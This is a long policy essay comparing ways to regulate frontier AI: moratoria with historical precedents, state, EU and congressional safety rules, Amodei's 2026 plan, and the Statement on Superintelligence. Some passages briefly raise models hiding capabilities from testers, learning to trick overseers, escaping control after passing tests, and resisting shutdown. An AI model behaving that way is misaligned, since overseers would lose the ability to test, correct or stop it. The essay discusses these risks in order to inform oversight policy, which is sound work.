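Who decides whether the conditions for ending a moratorium have been met matters as much as the conditions themselves. The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run that Amodei announced in November will last "at least" six weeks, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. That is natural for a voluntary measure, but a pause among competitors could hardly work this way, because each company would have an interest in finding that the conditions had been met. Hahn raises a similar concern about motives,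 noting that Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing only days before it published the report. He thinks governments should be wary of any scheme that leading laboratories design around their own preferences.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In its FAQs, the institute cites the moratorium on recombinant DNA as a precedent for pausing AI. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that altered bacteria could spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes.

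In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues throughout the world to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For a third type, which used ordinary animal DNA, the scientists asked only for careful thought. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

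The letter called for the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. It also called for an international meeting early the following year, so that the question of ending the halt would come up whether or not anyone felt ready.

Biologists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should proceed. They divided experiments into four levels of risk with matching precautions, which ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference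 on Recombinant DNA Molecules* kept a few experiments on hold, including copying genes from highly dangerous organisms and copying genes for toxins.

The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. Some experiments required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The institutes could enforce the guidelines without a statute because they funded most of the research and could withhold the money. As researchers gained experience and found the dangers minimal, the institutes relaxed the rules. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly.

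The scientists at Asilomar relied on the second alternative in their own condition, containment, and partly on weakened bacteria that they expected to have in the near future. They had not evaluated the hazards to any great extent. In their statement, they admitted that "nothing is known" about whether some of the altered bacteria could infect animals, and they called early estimates of risk intuitive. The scientists who judged whether the condition had been met also wanted to get back to work. They turned out to be right about the danger, but a similar decision about a more dangerous technology could have ended badly.

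The 1974 moratorium succeeded where the 2023 letter failed partly because Berg and colleagues, who called for it, worked in the field and gave up their own experiments. Three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signatories in 2023, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Molecular biologists in 1974 also had little money at stake, and most of those in the United States depended on a single funder.

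### Nuclear power in California since 1976

California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, adopted in 1976, is still in force. The California Energy Commission cannot approve a new fission plant until it finds that a way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste has been demonstrated. A related provision requires federal approval of technology for reprocessing spent fuel.

The utility PG&E challenged the moratorium, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026), the decision depended largely on the division of power between federal and state governments. Only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear plants, but a state may decide whether they make economic sense. California could argue that without a permanent site for the waste, nobody could predict what a plant would cost.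 The moratorium might have failed if the state had justified it by the danger of radiation.

California cannot meet the exit condition on its own, because the federal government is responsible for disposing of the waste. By law, the government should have begun accepting spent fuel in 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but legal and technical problems have kept it from opening, so the Energy Commission has never made the finding. The 1976 laws exempted certain plants, including the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, which started commercial operation in 1985 and 1986 and still produce waste that stays at the plant.

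Pressure to lift the moratorium has grown in 2026, partly because AI has increased demand for electricity, Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reports. In February, Assembly Member Lisa Calderon introduced a bill to exempt advanced reactors. That would have ended the moratorium in practice, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). The version that passed in August only ordered a study. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in late September, Newsroom America reports.

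Calderon complained that in 2021 the state's energy agencies had accepted nuclear power as clean but left it out of their models because of the moratorium. The legislature's new law lets agencies assess nuclear power despite the prohibition. A halt on frontier AI could similarly lead officials to stop studying systems that nobody was allowed to build.

The waste problem is still unsolved, and opponents of Calderon's bill still argue that nobody can work out the full cost of a plant without a disposal site. On that view, the moratorium's condition is doing what its drafters intended. But the moratorium has outlasted many of the worries behind it. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that the state's lawmakers are now much less concerned about stored fuel than about meeting their clean energy goals. The moratorium was meant to be temporary,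 but it has lasted 50 years because it depends on a decision by another government and has no fixed date for review.

The DNA moratorium had a meeting scheduled within months, and its participants could lift it for one type of experiment at a time. Drafters of an AI moratorium could copy both features, whatever condition they choose for ending it. The danger in the DNA case also turned out to be small, which drafters can't count on with AI.

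### Whether a halt only stores up progress

Some critics of a pause argue that it could make AI more dangerous than steady development would. During a moratorium on large training runs, manufacturers keep improving chips and researchers keep thinking of better methods. When the moratorium ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, so AI capabilities jump. These critics consider a jump worse than the same progress in small steps, because developers study each model to learn how to correct the faults of the next.

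Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that rate continued during a halt of *t* years, a developer could buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much computing power for the same money at the end of the halt.

- After six months, the gain is about 15%.
- After two years, it is about 74%.
- After ten years, it is sixteenfold.

Very little hardware progress would therefore have built up during a pause as long as the one the 2023 letter proposed, but an enormous amount would build up during a halt as long as California's. These figures exclude any extra chips that companies bought during the halt, though companies would probably buy fewer if they could not use them for frontier training.

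Drafters can also limit how many chips accumulate during a moratorium. S. 4214 would stop companies from installing new ones in American AI data centres, so much less hardware would be available when the moratorium ended. Another option is to lift a moratorium gradually, as the scientists at Asilomar did. After a ten-year halt, a regulator could double the permitted training compute every year, and developers would then need four years to use the sixteenfold gain. Critics reasonably fear that politicians under pressure may abandon any such schedule and lift the moratorium all at once.

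A limit on training compute does not stop researchers from finding ways to use compute more efficiently, and AI systems now help with this work. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. It reports that the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company cautions that this does not translate into an equal speedup of real training. Still, a halt that covered only large training runs could end with many new methods available, although researchers would not know which of them worked at full scale until they could try them.

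The same critics say that safety research would stagnate because researchers could test their ideas only on older models. This argument was stronger in 2023, when a halt would have limited them to GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable and can do some of the research themselves. Anthropic tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on this and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, the result suggests that safety work could advance considerably during a halt. Whether it would advance faster than new methods accumulate depends on how developers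 divide their staff and computers between the two, and a moratorium could also set rules for that division.

Rivals outside the moratorium are a more serious problem. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. In 2023 the institute replied that six months is too short for this to happen, but that is true only if the nearest rival is more than six months behind. In a longer halt, the rival's progress sets a deadline that isn't in the law, because pressure to resume will grow as the gap closes, whether or not anyone has met the exit condition.

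## Safety requirement: permission for those who meet a standard

Under a safety requirement, a company that passes the test can go ahead while a rival is still failing it, whereas a moratorium stops both companies until it ends. A safety requirement usually has no end date, and a developer must meet it again for each new model.

Some safety requirements only make a company publish a document, while others forbid it to act without a regulator's permission. A politician who promises "regulation" of frontier AI could mean either.

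### Five forms, from disclosure to prior approval

| Form | What the developer must do | Who must prove what? | Can the authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report information | The government must show that information is missing or false | No |
| Duty of process | Write a safety plan, follow it, admit auditors, report incidents | The developer must show that it took the steps; nobody must show that the model is safe | Usually not; it can impose fines |
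| Performance standard | Keep risk or capability within a stated level | Usually the government must prove a breach | Yes, at any stage the standard covers, but often too late |
| Waiting period | Give notice, then wait | The government must find grounds to object before time runs out | Yes, at the stage the wait covers |
| Prior approval | Get permission first | The developer must show that it meets the standard | Yes, at any stage that needs permission |

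A duty of process is easy to confuse with a performance standard. A rule that a restaurant must keep a cleaning log imposes a duty of process, while a limit on the bacteria in its soup is a performance standard. A restaurant with a perfect log can still poison its customers without breaking the log rule. Similarly, a developer under a duty of process could carry out every step in its safety plan and still lawfully release a dangerous model.

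A waiting period and prior approval differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. American merger law has used a waiting period since the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do not act, the merger can go ahead. To block it, they normally have to persuade a court. Under prior approval, the company may not proceed until the authority agrees. An understaffed regulator will therefore let too much through under a waiting period and hold too much up under prior approval.

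The order in the table is only a rough guide to strictness, which also depends on the stage of development at which a rule applies. A company that needs permission to release a model can still train it and use it internally, so a waiting period before training could constrain the company more.

### The state laws: write a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion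 in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Every developer above the compute threshold, large or not, must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

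The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company required to publish a framework. California cannot use the Act to stop a training run or a release. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such documents constrain anyone who does not want to be constrained. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Unlike a voluntary policy, however, the Act makes false statements about safety punishable.

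New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

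The bill that the New York legislature originally passed in June 2025 was stricter. It forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this performance standard. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar prohibition. Both states ended up with laws about plans and reports instead.

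### The European Union: a standard that companies set for themselves

The EU AI Act puts special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof.

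Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

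The Act does not define how much systemic risk is acceptable. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories define their own risk tiers, state which level they consider acceptable, and promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is an unusual performance standard because each company sets its own threshold. The Code covers four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

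The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand that the company reduce a particular risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so the burden of proof in that case is on the Commission. These powers apply to models on the European market. A signatory's promise also covers development, but the Commission has no general power to approve or refuse a training run.

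### The bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a testing programme but sets no standard that their models have to meet. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without joining the programme, which the Energy Department would run, and handing over code, training data and weights on request. A company that deployed anyway would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did terribly in the tests, so the bill would not require prior approval. The Energy Department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing.

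The FRONTIER Act has had two versions. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the July 2026 version would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that companies that defied the order would face civil or criminal penalties. This power would cover training, but only in an emergency. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described the bill as essentially a federal form of SB 53 and RAISE, and noted that it did not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

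The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July version would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but neither the revised bill nor its two rivals would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model needs approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The act is the clearest case of prior approval of the three, and it would move the burden of proof to the developer.

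The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines several forms of restriction. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could also require companies to limit growth in capabilities or "inputs to the development of frontier models", and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which case the safety requirement would include a ban on a method.

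| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Strictest form it contains | What the authority could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Duty of process | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Duty of process | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Performance standard that signatories set themselves | Availability on the EU market |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Duty of process | Release by a developer that refuses testing |
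| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Duty of process, with power to block | Models it finds dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Prior approval | Release without a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Performance standard set by the government | Release; development through emergency orders and limits on growth |

MONITOR has the strictest form of requirement, but SAFE applies earlier. Events in 2026 suggest the earlier stage deserves more attention. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026), MacCarthy and Beier recall that AI companies' experiments that summer led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved to the public, so a licence for release would not have prevented these attacks. Testing before internal use might have helped, if the tests had covered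 how the companies ran their experiments.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the head of Anthropic published the second part of the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five principles for a federal law. The law would apply only to frontier companies (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises the principles in some detail.

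1. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
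4. After completing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models.
5. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

Amodei calls the fourth principle a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and work on alignment and security would probably be exempt.

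Each of these waits is a small moratorium that forbids one use of one model and ends on a known date. Yet Amodei rejects a general pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

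These positions are compatible because the wait restricts only one use of the new model. For two or three months, the company's engineers could not use it to help design the next one, though they could continue that work with help from older models. The company could still sell the new model to customers from the first day, if the other rules allowed it.

How much that slows development depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose that a company completes a significantly stronger model every 120 days and would otherwise immediately use each one to help build the next. A 90-day wait leaves the new model only 30 days to help before its successor is finished, and a 60-day wait leaves 60. If the agency extended the wait beyond 120 days, no model could help build its immediate successor. But if a company needs a year between models, a 90-day wait still leaves nine months. The rule therefore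 slows development more when AI is improving faster, which is presumably what Amodei wants from a control rod.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, considers the waits too short. Yoon told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reports. The plan's wording would also let a company avoid the waits by releasing a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly more capable" than the one before. To prevent this, the law would have to require comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

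The power to block models could cause much longer halts. A company whose model crosses a threshold without the required safeguards would have to stop until it had them, however long that took. If nobody knew how to build adequate safeguards for that level of capability, every company that reached it would have to stop. The plan could then produce something close to the general pause that Amodei opposes. How likely this is depends on where the agency sets the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for them.

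Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to short halts too, though less strongly. In June 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and warned that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Three 90-day waits would use up that whole lead if each delayed American developers by the full 90 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because other work continues. Amodei's answer, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that the United States can slow China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

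Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it, which the essay leaves open. If so, Amodei opposes a pause mainly because it would be hard to get China to agree, and a verifiable treaty should change his mind. If not, he must think the benefits of AI and his confidence in safe development are enough to justify continuing.

### The objection that safety requirements favour the largest companies

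Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve itself instead of the public. He made the same accusation in October 2025 over Anthropic's support for SB 53, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported.

The argument is about fixed costs, because an audit costs roughly the same whether the company is rich or poor. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.02%. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that large laboratories can absorb such costs, but that the approach does not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use.

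Sacks also objects to the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs that Anthropic favours. He says it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models need, so the rules would cover developers far from the frontier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

This is a serious objection to a badly drafted rule, but lawmakers can largely answer it by exempting small companies. SB 53 already limits its most expensive duties to companies above its $500 million revenue threshold. Jack Clark of Anthropic defended the law in 2025 partly by arguing that thresholds protect start-ups. Custom models need not be a problem either. Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, a business that adapts someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

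According to the disclosure by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, a threshold of 10^27 would exempt most of them, even though Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. The open model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would fall below even the lower threshold.

An exemption for small companies could leave dangerous models uncovered, since a company with little revenue could still build one. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. SB 53 compromises between protecting small developers and covering every dangerous model by requiring smaller frontier developers to report incidents but not to publish a framework.

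Sacks had made a different argument in September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He told them to stop pretending they need an approval process that replaces product liability and to stop calling the evaluation group METR independent when it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

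Amodei agrees with him on liability. In passages of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. On the problem of slowing down alone, Amodei replies that the rules must be compulsory because one company that refuses to take part could endanger the public. Sacks's point about evaluators is harder to dismiss, because people who understand frontier models well enough to test them often know, or have worked for, the companies that make them. The SAFE draft gives the testing to government staff, which would reduce the conflict of interest if the government can hire enough competent people.

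The best evidence that Anthropic pursues its own interests is a draft bill it circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026. But the draft suggests a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. After Amodei's essay, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI made a similar criticism, saying that the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported and that it contained none of the sensible measures in the essay.

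Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft was meant to let the Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He added that some ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy.

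Such a procedure would leave the burden of proof on the government, which would have to persuade a judge while the company could presumably keep working. A licence would instead require the company to persuade the regulator. The draft's court procedure would pose little threat to a start-up or to Anthropic. Sacks may therefore be right to distrust Anthropic's motives, but its lobbying seems to favour rules too weak to restrain it rather than rules that only large companies can afford.

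### The objection that nobody can measure the safety they require

Other critics think safety requirements are far too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. Common Dreams reports their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They also speak of regulatory capture, but their concern is that the rules would be too easy to satisfy.

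A test can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that designs a working cyberattack during a test clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, it may succeed later with better tools, or it may have hidden what it can do. Common Dreams reports that employees of the leading companies already fear their newest models are learning to trick the people who oversee them.

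When nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court and the model would be released. An honestly run licensing scheme would keep the model off the market because the developer couldn't show it was safe. Westover and Sheffield's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require regulators to prove danger. To make it against prior approval, they must also argue that regulators under commercial and political pressure will accept weak evidence, which is plausible, particularly when a refusal would cost a company billions of dollars.

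Some requirements do not depend on measuring safety. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026 that WLRN describes, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems. An inspector can test this by asking the company to do it, although a test on a cooperative model is little evidence of what would happen with one that resists. Enforcing a limit on inputs to development, which the SAFE draft allows, requires only counting chips or operations. Amodei's waiting period requires judging whether a model is significantly more capable, but not whether it is safe. These rules can provide more time or keep options open, but they cannot establish when it is safe to proceed.

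In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024), who has since joined Anthropic, conceded that AI risks were poorly understood and that a mature method of assessing them could easily take decades. He recommended that companies start with rough safety practices now, see what goes wrong and revise them often, as they do with their products. He argued that critics should ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions, more than whether the first version is rigorous.

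This seems right for dangers that first appear in small ways. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 did limited damage and exposed faults in how companies ran their experiments, so developers and regulators could write better rules afterwards. But the method works only if there are early failures that people notice and survive. If a model behaved well in every test and then escaped human control, people would learn of the danger too late. Westover and Sheffield worry most about this case. Revisions also have to keep up with new models. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, by which time a company that completed a new model every four months would have built four more.

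## Forbidden until shown to be safe: ban, moratorium or licence?

Supporters of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* disagree about what kind of rule they signed. In Hardin's announcement, Max Tegmark says experts "want to ban" superintelligence. In the same announcement, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Castanet quoted Russell's denial in a news report headlined *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Hunt took the statement as grounds for a moratorium.

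The Statement describes a conditional prohibition, one that lawmakers are to lift once stated conditions hold. That is formally a kind of moratorium, but whether it would work like one depends on the Statement's wording, which is only thirty words.

### The Statement, clause by clause

The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The word "prohibition" doesn't commit them to either a ban or a moratorium, since both are prohibitions. The word "development" makes their rule stricter than the MONITOR Act, which would require approval only for release. A company that trained a superintelligence would break the signatories' rule even if it never released the system.

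But a developer cannot be sure in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reads it as ruling out any step with a substantial chance of directly producing one. On that reading, someone would have to estimate that chance before each very large training run and decide whether it was too high, which is much of what a licensing office does.

The prohibition is "not lifted before" scientists agree and the public supports it. This wording makes both conditions necessary, but it does not require lawmakers to lift the prohibition once they are met. People with opposite hopes could therefore sign. In Hardin's announcement, the actor Stephen Fry sees no need to reach for superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary", while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to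 find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Keeping the prohibition forever, even after both conditions were met, would please Fry and Moore and disappoint Bengio, but it would not contradict the text. Hardin's own summary uses "until" instead, which most people would read as a promise that the prohibition will end.

The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". In March 2026 the same institute, the Future of Life Institute, published a restatement, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, that changed "will be done" to "can be done". Surgeons agree that a heart transplant can be done safely, but whether the next one will be depends on the hospital. Before scientists can agree on "can", someone has to find a method that works. Agreeing on "will" also requires them to trust every developer who is free to start, which is hardly possible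 without rules that make developers use the method. If lawmakers took "will" literally, they could end the prohibition only by replacing it with a safety requirement.

Neither version names anyone to certify that a consensus exists. Lawmakers can specify who decides, as Congress did in 2008 for phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. According to GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress permanently banned more than a trace of three phthalates in toys and child care articles. It restricted three others only until the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a final rule, and it told the Commission to appoint an expert panel to examine the health effects within 18 months. The panel took about four years, and the interim prohibition lasted from February 2009 to April 2018. The Commission then allowed two of the three chemicals again and made the prohibition on the third permanent.

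This conditional prohibition did end, though it took nine years. The law named a panel, set a deadline that was badly missed, and required an agency to decide. Congress did not require a consensus, since the Commission could act on one panel's report. An AI law could likewise rely on the report of one panel on superintelligence, but the main political fight would then be over who sits on it.

Scientists are far from agreeing that anyone could build superintelligence safely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Whether scientists could ever agree depends partly on the standard of safety. They would probably never agree that safety had been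 proved, but they could agree that the risk had fallen to an acceptable level, which is Mowshowitz's standard, if they also agreed on what that level is.

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. If Congress lifted the prohibition, its vote would already be some evidence of public support, so the condition would add little. Requiring a referendum would make the prohibition harder to lift. The text also has no provision for restoring the prohibition if the public later changes its mind.

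One commenter under Mowshowitz's post asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, has ever met both criteria, and suspects they are an excuse to stop AI more or less for ever. Most technologies never had to, because people showed their support by buying them. But at least one has come close. British law used to forbid fertility clinics to create babies with mitochondria (small structures that supply cells with energy) from a second woman. Between 2011 and 2014 an expert panel reviewed the method's safety three times, and the fertility regulator consulted the public and found general support. In 2015 Parliament voted to allow the method, and the regulator now licenses clinics and approves each case. So both conditions can be met, at least for a technique whose failures would harm a few families rather than everyone. A licence replaced the prohibition, as the word "will" would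 suggest.

### Tegmark's safety standards and Ball's answer

Tegmark himself moved towards a licence in his debate with Dean Ball in November 2025. Ball complained that a ban would forbid too much, because superintelligence is hard to define. When the host asked how a law could define it, Tegmark replied that it did not need to. In Shapira's transcript, he proposes an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. If plausible experts thought a system might cause harm, such as by teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or by escaping control, its developer would have to show independent experts that it would not. A company that could not show this would have to come back when it could.

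In the longer transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark adds that the system would have levels, like the one for drugs, so translation software would face hardly any rules. He expects a golden age for most AI under this system. He thinks only the race to superintelligence would slow noticeably, because nobody could make a safety case for it yet, and he would be content to wait 20 years.

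Ball answered that Tegmark was now asking for "a kind of licensing regime" rather than a ban. Tegmark agreed that other industries had inspired his proposal.

Ball was right about the label, but Tegmark's standards differ from the Statement in more ways than either of them made explicit. The Statement would make all developers wait for the same event, while under Tegmark's standards experts would judge each company's case separately. The standards also drop the requirement for public buy-in. Experts would weigh benefits against harms without consulting voters, just as a drug company does not have to show that the public wants its pill. In his closing remarks, Ball pointed out that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

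He did not like the licence much better. His first objection was that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that each part meets a technical standard, down to the chemistry of the turbines, he said, not to prove that its plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write such standards for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark replied that a regulator need only set the overall target, such as flight hours between failures, and let companies work out how to reach it.

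Ball also worries that a regulator with power over such a general technology would not limit itself to catastrophic risks. He would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, but its results would not concern him, because he expects the justices to vote no unanimously. But a board of unions and other interested groups, asked whether a model might eliminate jobs, could block a very useful one. Tegmark offered to start with just one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its model will not overthrow the US government.

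Drafters can largely deal with the second worry. A statute can list the only grounds on which the regulator may refuse, and a court can overturn a refusal on any other ground. A later legislature could lengthen the list, and Ball thinks the industries that AI threatens would press it to do so.

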